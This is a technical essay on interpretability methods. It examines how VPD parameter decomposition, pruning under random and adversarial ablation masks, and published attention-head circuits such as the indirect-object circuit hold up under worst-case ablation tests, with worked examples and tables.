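The VPD paper describes its decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps of adversarial search and not at all robust to 160 or more. The number of steps is an appealing but possibly misleading way to judge whether a failure is realistic (few steps) or exotic (many steps).

The noise example shows why limiting the number of search steps doesn't work. When many small contributions add up, a search can reach the worst mask in about ten steps, even though Bushnaq and colleagues want to excuse such failures. But it may never find a serious failure surrounded by flat gradients. The step count measures how easy a failure is to find by following gradients, and it would change with a different optimiser.

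Nor do more steps allow larger ablations, because the learning rate falls in proportion. The longer search is only more precise.

Noise also seems unlikely to explain the very high losses in long searches. The search that reached a KL divergence of 40 ran for 320 steps. It had to use the same sources for all 128 texts in its batch and, going by the paper's notation, for all 512 positions in each text. In the example with independent signs, a mask shared across that many positions could produce an average shift of only about 0.16. The comparison is rough, because similar words recur in similar contexts and noise in a trained network is surely less independent than in the example. Still, it suggests that much of the damage comes from defects that many texts share. Bushnaq and colleagues don't attribute the losses to noise either. They call the decomposition less robust than they would like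 and suspect that substantially higher robustness is achievable.

It would be better to define a budget by which subcomponents the search can ablate, how far it can ablate them, and how many inputs each mask must apply to. One could then run the strongest available search within those limits and check the resulting mask on new texts. For merging explanations, for example, the search could be limited to restoring sets of subcomponents that matter on other texts. These limits would ensure that any failure is relevant, however many steps the search took to find it.

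The limits on the search would have to change with the size of the model. The May 2026 forum announcement of VPD, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), calls parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". If a larger network had a million noisy parts instead of 10,000, each small enough that the intact noise still added up to about 1, the worst mask for a single input would shift the output by 500 instead of 50. Random masks would still shift it by 0.58. To keep the search to an average shift of 3.5, it would have to use the same mask for 12,800 inputs instead of 128.

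## What each test keeps when explaining a single prediction

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", VPD's target model predicts "her" after "lost" with probability 0.586. The causal importance predictor marks every subcomponent the model needs for its full output at every position, not just those behind this one prediction. At the average of 205 subcomponents per position, that would be about 615 for the three words up to "lost".

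Bushnaq and colleagues shortened the list with a second round of optimisation, which they call pruning. They ran it with random and adversarial masks together, with random masks alone, and with neither. The three versions gave very different explanations of the same prediction.

### How pruning works

Pruning adjusts only the causal importances, for one prompt.

1. Run the trained predictor on the prompt and record g for every subcomponent at every token position.
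2. Fix every g that is already 0. The others start at the predictor's values and are free to change.
3. Choose masks, run the masked model, and record the probability p of the correct word at the position of interest.
4. Adjust the free causal importances to lower -ln(p) plus a penalty on their size.
5. Repeat the last two steps, 2,000 times for the princess prompt.

The subcomponents that still have a g above 0 at the end make up the explanation. With both kinds of masks, the loss is

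0.5 × (-ln p under random masks) + 0.5 × (-ln p under adversarial masks) + λ × (sum of g^0.3)

λ sets the size of the penalty for keeping a subcomponent. The exponent of 0.3 makes the sum behave roughly like a count, since a g of 1 adds 1 and a g of 0.1 still adds about 0.5. A four-step gradient search produces the adversarial masks, and it can adjust only the subcomponents that the predictor marked as important on the prompt.

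The version with neither kind of mask sets every source to 0, so the optimisation never tests what happens when part of a discarded subcomponent comes back.

Bushnaq and colleagues draw each result as an attribution graph, with the remaining subcomponents as nodes and edges that estimate how strongly one subcomponent directly affects another. To compute an edge, they measure how fast the later subcomponent's activation changes with the earlier one's, while blocking any effect that passes through other subcomponents, then multiply this rate by the earlier subcomponent's activation and its g. If the rate is 0.2, the activation is 5 and g is 1, the edge has a strength of 1. The edges aren't used to choose the nodes, and the graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output.

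### The princess and the prince

The table gives the probability of "her" for each explanation of the princess prompt.

| Masks used in pruning | Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Random only | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Neither | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

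A researcher who tested the six-part explanation only with random masks would accept it, because the masked model predicts "her" even more confidently than the target model does. But four steps of gradient search find masks that keep all six parts and still reduce the probability of "her" to almost zero. Using random masks during pruning doesn't solve the problem, because the 14-part explanation it produces fails just as badly.

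The fall from 1.000 to 0.443 makes the 150-part explanation look much worse than it is. No explanation can have a worst case above 0.586, because the permitted settings include leaving everything intact, which gives that value. Still, 0.443 is noticeably lower, and Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that even this graph misses some of the relevant computation.

A repeat of the experiment used "The prince lost his crown", where the target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Pruning with both kinds of masks kept 160 subcomponents. With all other subcomponents removed, the probability of "his" was 1.000. It was 0.998 under random masks and 0.383 under adversarial ones. Pruning with neither kind of mask again left six subcomponents, which were enough to produce "his" but failed the adversarial test.

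Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 also appear in the prince graph at the same position. If both prompts had the same 615 candidates and pruning picked among them at random, we would expect an overlap of about 39. This is some evidence that the larger graphs aren't arbitrary, though the two prompts share most of their words.

The forum post *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls adversarial ablation "pretty important" for finding which nodes matter, and its doubts also apply to subnetworks found by other methods.

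### Rival words

Six subcomponents can produce the right word and still be a poor explanation. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six push "her" up but don't suppress the pathways that would predict something else. When those pathways are removed, nothing needs suppressing, so the six are enough to produce the word.

For example, an invented model has two possible outputs, "her" and "his", and three components. H adds 2 to the score of "her", R adds 4 to the score of "his", and S subtracts 2.5 from it. "Her" scores 2 and "his" scores 1.5, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.62 for "her".

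| Components kept | Others removed | Others at half strength | Worst mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| H and S | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

H alone looks like a complete explanation until a search restores R, the rival, without S, which normally suppresses R. Adversarial pruning therefore has to keep S as well as H. It doesn't need to keep R, because removing R only makes "her" more likely. As a result, H and S alone give "her" a probability of 0.99, well above the intact model's 0.62. The 150-part graph has the same pattern, with a probability of 1.000 compared with 0.586 in the intact model.

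### What the six subcomponents do explain

The six are still useful, because they form two pathways that match the strongest ones in the 150-part graph almost exactly.

Four of the six components carry the information that the princess is female. Two of these are in the first layer's MLP block at "princess", one is in the fourth layer's value matrix at the same word, and one is in the fourth layer's output matrix at "lost". The other two components, in the third layer's MLP block at "lost", respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely to follow.

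Removing the first pathway's last subcomponent, which is in the fourth layer's output matrix, changes the target model's top prediction from "her" to "his". This is direct evidence that the pathway matters in the intact model.

The six subcomponents from the prince prompt also have a gender pathway and a verb pathway. The four in the gender pathway are less specific, since they respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it. The princess ablation fits this, because "his" is also what the model predicts once the female signal is gone. (The prince six were optimised to produce "his", however, so it would be good to see what they do on prompts with no gender at all.)

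The princess six also work on a prompt they weren't chosen for. On "The lady lost her crown", keeping only the same six at the same positions gives "her" a probability of 0.895. Under random masks the probability is 0.275, far below the 0.969 on the original prompt. We can't tell how much of that drop is a failure without the target model's own probability for this sentence. The six generalise most clearly when only they are kept, which is the one setting pruning chose them for.

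The short explanation also leaves out how the model directs its attention, since none of its six parts is in a query or key matrix. With all of those matrices ablated, each attention head should spread its attention evenly, as Christensen and Smith pointed out for their own decomposition. "Princess" then gets a third of the attention from "lost" because there are only three words so far. In a long text, an even spread would dilute the contribution from "princess", so the six parts would probably do worse. The 150-part graph includes the relevant key subcomponent, which is important on almost every token and belongs to a general mechanism for attending to the previous word.

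So the six subcomponents are enough to produce the output when no others are active. They show where the gender information comes from and which layers carry it, but not why the full model predicts "her" when hundreds of other subcomponents are also active.

Whether all 150 are necessary is less certain. Bushnaq and colleagues think all of them probably play some role, because the optimisation would otherwise have removed them. That is plausible, but gradient descent doesn't always find the shortest list, and when components can substitute for each other, more than one list can be right.

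### The closing bracket

The second case study uses the prompt `< u , v >`. After "v", the target model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547. Pruning with both kinds of masks kept 158 subcomponents, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar symbols. Pruning with neither kind kept 14. These predict the bracket when all other subcomponents are removed, but fail completely under adversarial masks.

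Here too, the short list contains parts that matter. In both graphs, the same two MLP subcomponents contribute most to `>`, one in the third layer and one in the fourth. Removing the third-layer subcomponent from the target model lowers the probability of `>` to 0.243, removing the fourth-layer one lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other symbols, such as a round closing bracket, so it still seems to detect that something is open but not what it is.

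The most informative result concerns attention in the second layer (layer 1 in the paper's zero-based numbering). The 158-part graph includes five subcomponents of this layer's attention output matrix at "v". Bushnaq and colleagues removed these five subcomponents in three settings.

| Setting | Probability of `>` after removing the five |
|---|---|
| Target model, everything else intact | 0.015 |
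| Pruned graph, adversarial masks on the other subcomponents | 0.021 |
| Pruned graph, all other subcomponents removed | about 1.000 |

Removing these five from the target model ruins its prediction. The most likely next token becomes the end-of-document marker, with a probability of only 0.056. But a researcher who ran the pruned graph on its own would conclude that the five do nothing.

This is better evidence than the princess scores because it doesn't rest on the adversarial search alone. Removing five subcomponents from an otherwise intact model is an ordinary experiment, whereas one could object that the masks found for the princess prompt are settings nobody would choose. Its result contradicts the result of the test that keeps only the important parts.

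It also means that someone who knows which five to remove can find this failure without an adversary. The pathway that Bushnaq and colleagues trace through the 14-part graph runs from the opening bracket through the third layer's attention and skips the second layer's. Anyone who suspected the omission could check it with one run of the target model.

The attention layers also work partly in series. In the third layer, one of the queries that look for an opening bracket depends on information that the second layer brought to "v". Removing the third layer's attention outputs at "v" from the target model lowers the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.02, while the probability of the round closing bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of the square one from 0.015 to 0.075. The third layer therefore seems to help the model choose the right kind of bracket.

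Some parts of the larger graph aren't about brackets. Removing the fourth layer's attention outputs essentially destroys the prediction, but almost all of that damage comes from losing a single subcomponent. If that subcomponent is kept, the probability only falls from 0.547 to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think it mainly keeps activations at their usual size. A full account of the prediction has to include such a part because the model fails without it, even though it doesn't help explain how the model handles brackets.

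### Did the penalty make the difference?

The larger and smaller explanations also differ in how heavily pruning penalised each subcomponent.

| Prediction | Penalty λ and number kept, both kinds of masks | Penalty λ and number kept, neither |
|---|---|---|
| "her" after "lost" | 0.09: 150 kept | 1.0: 6 kept |
| "his" after "lost" | 0.05: 160 kept | 1.0: 6 kept |
| `>` after "v" | 0.05: 158 kept | 0.1: 14 kept |
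| `>` after "u" | 0.1: 162 kept | not reported |

On the princess prompt, a subcomponent had to lower the reconstruction loss about 11 times as much to be included in the six-part explanation as in the 150-part one. On the prince prompt, the ratio was 20. The stricter threshold alone may explain some of the gap between 150 and 6, so we can't treat that gap as the number of subcomponents that only adversarial masks reveal.

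The bracket prompt is a fairer comparison because its penalties differ only by a factor of two. The larger graph is still 11 times the size of the smaller one. The target model also predicts `>` after "u", with a probability of 0.119. Pruning for that prediction with both kinds of masks and a penalty of 0.1 kept 162 subcomponents. At the same penalty, pruning for the prediction after "v" with neither kind of mask kept 14. These are different predictions, and the larger graph had 4,000 optimisation steps instead of 2,000. But pruning usually settles within a few hundred steps, and the change of position seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference.

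A cleaner experiment would prune one prediction at several penalties, with and without adversarial masks, and compare explanations of the same size. If 150 subcomponents chosen without those masks also withstood the adversarial search, the size of the list would matter more than how pruning chose it. A longer list has an advantage because the search can't ablate anything on it. With 615 candidates, the search can ablate about 609 around the six-part explanation and 465 around the 150-part one. That reduction of a quarter probably doesn't explain a rise from below 0.0005 to 0.443 on its own, but adding 144 random candidates to the six would be an easy way to check.

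The penalty may explain why pruning stopped at six subcomponents, but the six-part explanation still fails. The remaining subcomponents are not always dispensable, since the search found a combination of them whose ablation ruins the prediction.

### Rewarding the right word

Pruning rewards a high probability for "her", whereas VPD's training rewards matching all of the target model's probabilities. A masked model that gives "her" a probability of 1.000 therefore scores better in pruning than one that gives 0.586, even though 0.586 is the target model's probability.

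Bushnaq and colleagues treat the very high scores of graphs pruned without an adversary as further evidence that these graphs are unfaithful. But their adversarially pruned graphs also reach 1.000, which on the princess prompt is further from the target than the six-part graph's 0.895. The scores above the target's probably reflect the objective more than the masks.

To see how much the choice of measure matters, we can treat all words other than "her" as one outcome and calculate the KL divergence from the target model. This gives a lower limit on the full divergence, because probability can also move among the other words.

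| Masks | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| All others removed | at least 2.5 | at least 0.3 |
| Random | at least 2.2 | at least 0.8 |
| Adversarial | at least 0.04 | at least 3.8 |

On this measure, the longer explanation is worse than the shorter one in the first two rows. Something outside the 150 subcomponents normally keeps the probability of "her" down to 0.586, and removing it changes the output a great deal. Those outside parts are dispensable only in the sense that ablating them doesn't make "her" much less likely. The graph therefore shows what keeps the correct word likely, but leaves out at least some of what lowers its probability.

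The paper also describes a version of pruning that uses the KL divergence over all words at the chosen position. That version would penalise a probability of 1.000 and probably have to keep the rivals too. It would be better for explaining why the model's probability is only 59 percent.

### Only four steps

The adversarial scores come from a weak search. It takes four steps with a learning rate of 1, so a source can cross its whole range in one step and the search has little chance to fine-tune the masks. The number of steps times the learning rate is 4, twice the rule of thumb for evaluating a decomposition. Longer searches did far more damage when run on the decomposition as a whole.

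This hardly matters for the six- and 14-part explanations, because four steps were enough to break them, but it matters a lot for the larger graphs. The 0.443 for "her" and the 0.383 for "his" are only upper limits on the worst case, and pruning had optimised both graphs against a search of the same strength. A longer search might find masks that break them too, and pruning against that search might keep many more than 150 subcomponents, some perhaps only to guard against noise.

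## The same comparison for circuits of attention heads and edges

In 2022, researchers had already seen an explanation based on attention heads pass random tests even though a search could find cases where it failed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

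They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before softmax turns those scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others reduce attention to "John", and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers" make the right answer less likely. Eight "backup name movers" take over when the three main ones are removed, so the logit difference falls by only 5 percent.

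To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's mean output over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's.

The circuit also relied on the MLP blocks, all of which they left intact. Removing any single MLP block after the first does little damage, but removing all eleven together lowers the logit difference to -1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name. Testing these blocks one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the task doesn't need them.

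### Damaging the circuit and the model alike

A score of 87 percent doesn't show that the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, and either one is enough to do the task. An explanation that includes only one of them will score perfectly but omit the other.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness criterion. Let C be the circuit, M the full model and F the average logit difference. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, the incompleteness score

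| F(C without K) - F(M without K) |

should be small. In the example of the two identical circuits, let K be the whole circuit that the explanation names. Removing K from the explanation leaves nothing, while removing it from the model leaves the twin, which still does the job.

The completeness criterion amounts to repeating the all-together test with different parts of the circuit missing. It treats everything outside the circuit as a single block, fully present in M and fully absent in C. The any-combination condition in SPD and VPD instead keeps the important components whole and varies everything else.

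An explanation can meet either condition and fail the other.

| Output | Claimed circuit | Largest incompleteness score | Largest change from ablating the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | A | 1 | 0 |
| 5k + a - b | K | 0 | 1 |

In the first model, B is a backup for A. No change to B has any effect while A is intact, but B takes over when A is removed. In the second, A and B cancel each other out. The completeness criterion never separates them, so it does not detect the effect of removing only one.

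Disabling a behaviour by deleting its circuit requires completeness, because a backup could otherwise restore the behaviour. The any-combination condition is needed instead for adding other components to an explanation without changing its output.

The bracket experiment with VPD effectively tested completeness. Removing five attention subcomponents ruined the target model's prediction but did not visibly change the prediction of the pruned graph run on its own. By Wang and colleagues' criterion, the graph was therefore incomplete, even though it had been pruned against an adversary.

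### What greedy search found

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Testing each on 100 sentences, in both the circuit and the model, would take about 13 billion runs. Wang and colleagues instead tested ten subsets drawn uniformly at random, whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and subsets built with a greedy search.

The greedy search starts with an empty set K. At each step it draws ten random heads from those left in the circuit, tries removing each, and adds to K the one whose removal has the largest effect. The search is repeated ten times.

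Random subsets and whole classes gave only small incompleteness scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. (The match with the circuit's own 87 percent is a coincidence.) A gap of 3.09 means the odds between the two names differ by a factor of about 22.

Ten random subsets is a small sample, and random sampling also rarely produces small subsets. A random subset contains 13 of the 26 heads on average, and only 1.4 percent of all subsets contain seven or fewer. The four greedy subsets that Wang and colleagues list have between four and seven heads, taken from several classes. Ten random draws have about a 14 percent chance of including a subset with seven or fewer heads, let alone a damaging one. Uniform random masks in VPD have the same weakness.

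The search may also have missed worse subsets. Wang and colleagues describe it as maximising the incompleteness score, but the algorithm they print picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. A head whose removal hurts the model but leaves the circuit unaffected would rank low. The reported 3.09 is therefore a lower bound on the maximum incompleteness score.

They ran the same tests on a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers, among others. With nothing removed, its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's is off by 0.46. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that the naive circuit is incomplete, but the greedy search produced similarly large scores for both circuits. The random test was therefore better for ranking the two circuits, and the greedy search was better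 for showing that neither is complete.

The naive circuit may score so well partly because its omissions cancel out. Removing the two negative name movers from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. The naive circuit omits these heads, but it also omits eight heads that can raise the logit difference, which probably offsets some of the increase.

### Worst inputs instead of worst masks

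A circuit can also match the model on most sentences and fail badly on a few. To look for such failures, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits on many inputs and reported the worst results as well as the average.

One was Wang and colleagues' circuit for names in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit, in the same model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer attention-only model, predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function.

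Each test uses two inputs for the same task. The circuit runs on one, and every edge outside the circuit carries the activation it would have on the other. For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all million pairs. They also ran a milder version in which the replacement had to resemble the input, as in the original studies. In the names task, for example, the two sentences had to share the same place and object.

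| Circuit | Replacement input | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Names | similar | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | similar | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | similar | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With similar replacements, the names circuit has a modest average divergence, but its worst cases are ordinary sentences on which it confidently gives the wrong name. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the text ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob". The greater-than circuit does much better, and its most likely answer matches the model's even on its ten worst pairs with unrestricted replacements.

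In six of the ten worst pairs for the names circuit with unrestricted replacements, the object is a kiss or a necklace. By itself, this is weak evidence of a pattern, since one sentence about Erica, Justin and a kiss accounts for four of the six, but the pattern also appears when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso group all the pairs by object. They suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts.

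In the docstring failures, by contrast, seven of the ten worst pairs use the same replacement function, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit predicts "file" in all seven, although the actual input contains no such parameter, so the left-out edges are carrying the wrong answer into the circuit. This still shows that those edges can affect the output, but some of the damage comes from information the replacement adds rather than from the loss of the original information.

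The method draws random pairs and looks at the upper end of the distribution of divergences. Despite the title, it involves no search, so its guarantees are those of random sampling. About 1,050 independent draws are enough to obtain a value that exceeds the true 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence, but the largest divergence in the sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

The mask never varies either, since all the left-out edges are replaced together. If A and B cancel on every input, as in 5k + a - b, trying more inputs will not reveal that removing only A changes the output. A search over masks will also miss a component that matters only for kisses if the test sentences never mention one. VPD's evaluation searches over masks and averages over inputs, so its worst figure of 40 is an average over many texts under one harmful choice of sources, while the 14.64 in the table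 comes from a single pair.

### The score depends on the replacement

In the table, requiring similar replacements lowers the names circuit's mean divergence to about a ninth of its value without that requirement, even though the circuit and the model are the same. Miller and colleagues studied this sensitivity more systematically. They listed seven earlier studies and found that no two ablated components in quite the same way.

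Miller and colleagues then retested the names circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as edges between heads but tested by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced individual edges, at the token positions specified by the circuit, the median score rose from below 100 percent of the model's logit difference to well above it. Using resampled activations instead of means lowered the scores, and replacing activations at every token position lowered them further. Some combinations of these methods scored below 0 percent, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

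The score even depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89 percent. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to 138. In the real data, a few prompts have scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's logit difference on them is close to zero.

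Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers whose algorithms are known because a program called Tracr compiles them from written code. In one of these models, an edge carries positional information that the model needs. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its activation with one from another input preserves the information, because the third token is third in every input, so the edge seems dispensable. Both results are correct, because whether an edge is dispensable depends on what replaces its activation.

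One option is to choose the replacement that does the least damage, whereas an adversarial search looks for the one that does the most. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* introduced this idea, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, also uses it. For each component, *MIB* starts from the mean activation and uses gradient descent to find the constant vector that minimizes the model's loss on the task. If even the best constant ruins the output, the task depends on something in the component's activation that varies with the input. If a constant works, the model may still rely on the component to supply it.

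*MIB* finds each vector with the rest of the model intact but uses the vectors together when it looks for circuits. A vector that works well on its own may no longer be the best choice once hundreds of other components have been replaced.

### Random masks for finding circuits

Random partial ablation has also been used outside parameter decomposition. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson use it in a method called uniform gradient sampling to decide which edges belong in a circuit.

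Each edge has a probability of being kept, and training should raise this probability if keeping the edge lowers the loss. One could measure that by running the model with and without the edge, but doing so for every edge would be slow. Instead, the method sets an edge to a random strength α between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) and takes the gradient of the loss L with respect to α. If every other edge is either kept or removed, then

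L(1) - L(0) = average of dL/dα over all α from 0 to 1

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the gradient of the loss with respect to an edge's strength α, averaged over α from 0 to 1, equals the change in loss from restoring the edge. For example, suppose the loss is 4(1 - α)^2, so it is 4 without the edge and 0 with it. At full strength the gradient is zero, which would wrongly suggest that the edge doesn't matter. Over all strengths, the gradient -8(1 - α) averages -4, which is the change in loss. A single random α gives a noisy estimate of that average.

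SPD also draws strengths uniformly, but it averages the loss rather than the gradient. The earlier component with output ReLU(2m - 1) + ReLU(1 - 2m) has a squared error of 0 when it is whole or absent, and 1 at half strength. The gradients on either side of half strength cancel, so averaging them over uniformly drawn strengths gives an effect of zero. SPD's average loss is 1/3, which counts against treating the component as dispensable. Li and Janson use partial strengths to measure the effect of complete removal, whereas SPD also requires the explanation to hold under partial removal.

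Li and Janson chose not to optimise the strengths directly because they expected edges to settle at whatever intermediate strength gives the lowest loss, instead of being fully kept or fully removed.

### Hypothesis tests and random circuits

Researchers can also ask how surprising a circuit's performance is. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied three strict statistical tests to six circuits, two built by hand with Tracr and four found in trained models.

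| Test | What an ideal circuit should do | Trained-model circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the full model on about half of the inputs | none |
| Independence | When removed, leave a model whose scores are unrelated to the original's | induction |
| Minimality | Have no edge that matters as little as one from a randomly added path | induction, docstring |

Both hand-built circuits pass all three tests. Among the others, the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, does best. The names and greater-than circuits pass none of the tests.

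The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.001 too low on every input would fail with enough data. One that scores 10 too high on half of the inputs and 10 too low on the other half would pass, although it is a far worse copy of the model. Passing any of these tests means only that the test found no violation in the data, which is more likely when there is little data. Shi and colleagues consider a pass strong evidence for a circuit, but that depends on how large a violation the test could have detected.

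They also propose a less strict standard: the circuit should reproduce the model better than a chosen share of random circuits do. They conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used random circuits on a larger scale in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their main task, the model must continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. For example, if a prompt contains six words, then ten others, then the first five again, the model should predict the sixth. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC, an automatic method that prunes edges one at a time.

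| Model | Edges in total | Average share kept | Average overlap between two circuits for equally common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | 58.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | 44.6% |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | 47.8% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | 38.5% |

The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that are in at least one of them. Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. Removing the circuit from the model left an accuracy of 0 percent in 69 cases and at most 0.44 percent in the other six.

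This is strong evidence that the circuits matter for the task, but a random set is easy to beat. To copy a word, information has to pass from the input through at least two heads to the output, which takes a chain of at least three edges. In Pythia-1.4b, a random set that keeps 2.8 percent of the edges has about a 1 in 46,000 chance of containing any given chain of three. There are many possible chains, but most random sets are probably mostly disconnected edges, especially since Makou and colleagues didn't require their edges to connect.

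Comparing a claimed circuit with random circuits is also a different test from random ablation. The comparison varies which components are kept and always removes the rest, while a random ablation test keeps the claimed circuit and varies what happens to everything else.

| Output | Claimed circuit | Compared with other circuits of the same size | When the rest is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5k + a - b | K | Gives the right output of 5, while A gives 1 and B gives -1 | Removing only A lowers the output to 4 |
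| min(1, a + b) | A | No better than B | The output never changes |

So a circuit can outperform every alternative circuit even though its performance depends on how the left-out parts are ablated. A circuit can also perform well however those parts are ablated but no better than the alternatives, because the model contains several copies of the same mechanism.

Makou and colleagues found something like the second case in real models. Circuits with quite different edges worked almost equally well, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' accuracy. An edge can therefore be dispensable in one circuit but included in another, as with backups. Its absence from a single circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

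The circuits would also make it possible to check the any-combination condition with little compute. If everything outside one circuit is dispensable, then adding the edges of another circuit from the same model should not change the output. These edges are a far more realistic test than arbitrary masks because they come from another explanation of the same behaviour.

The results also confirm how much the choice of replacement activations affects accuracy. ACDC had found the circuits using resampled activations. When means were used instead, accuracy on the words used for extraction ranged from 14 to 68 percent, and with zeros it fell almost to chance in the larger models.

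### Would published circuits survive a search over masks?

Bushnaq and colleagues think that subnetworks found by earlier methods with learned masks would be very unlikely to survive adversarial ablation. Their milder complaint about earlier uses of SPD, including the one on GPT-2 small, is that nobody had measured how those decompositions respond to adversarial masks.

A good deal of indirect evidence supports the prediction. In VPD's case study, a six-part explanation that did well under random masks collapsed after four search steps. Greedy search also broke the names circuit, which random subsets had failed to break. In small image networks, Hadad and colleagues found that many ordinary circuits failed once the replacement values could vary.

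To test the prediction directly, one would have to keep a published circuit whole and search for a harmful way to ablate the heads or edges outside it. None of these results is that test, because the six-part explanation is made of subcomponents rather than heads, Wang and colleagues searched for damaging removals inside their circuit, and the image networks are tiny.

The naive names circuit looks vulnerable to an adversarial search because it leaves out the two negative name movers, and the search could restore just those two heads. In the full circuit, their presence lowers the logit difference from 4.07 to 3.10. If they have a similar effect in the naive circuit, restoring them would lower its score by about a quarter.

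Defenders of circuits could reply that the test is unfair. No attention head runs at 40 percent strength in normal use, and a blend of its real output and a mean might be a vector that later layers have never received. The best argument for partial ablation is that the boundaries between subcomponents are partly arbitrary. This argument is weaker for heads, because the architecture sets the boundaries between them. But Bushnaq and colleagues found that some attention mechanisms in their small model are spread over several heads. If that is common, a head may be no more natural as a unit than half a subcomponent.

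Defenders could also say that nobody claimed that much. Wang and colleagues claimed that their heads account for most of the model's performance on one kind of sentence, and they reported that the circuit fails the hardest tests. A damaging mask wouldn't refute that claim, only the further claim that the other 118 heads can be ignored. Any comparison with VPD should use the same search on both, since VPD's decomposition also fails badly when the search is long enough.

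Removing or restoring only whole heads would avoid the dispute about partial ablation. The 118 heads outside the names circuit can be on or off in about 3 × 10^35 ways, but a greedy search needs at most 7,021 evaluations if it starts with all of them removed and, at each step, restores whichever head does the most damage when restored. Partial ablation could not explain any harmful combination the search found. Finding none would be some evidence that Bushnaq and colleagues are too pessimistic about this circuit, although a greedy search can miss heads that do damage only in pairs.
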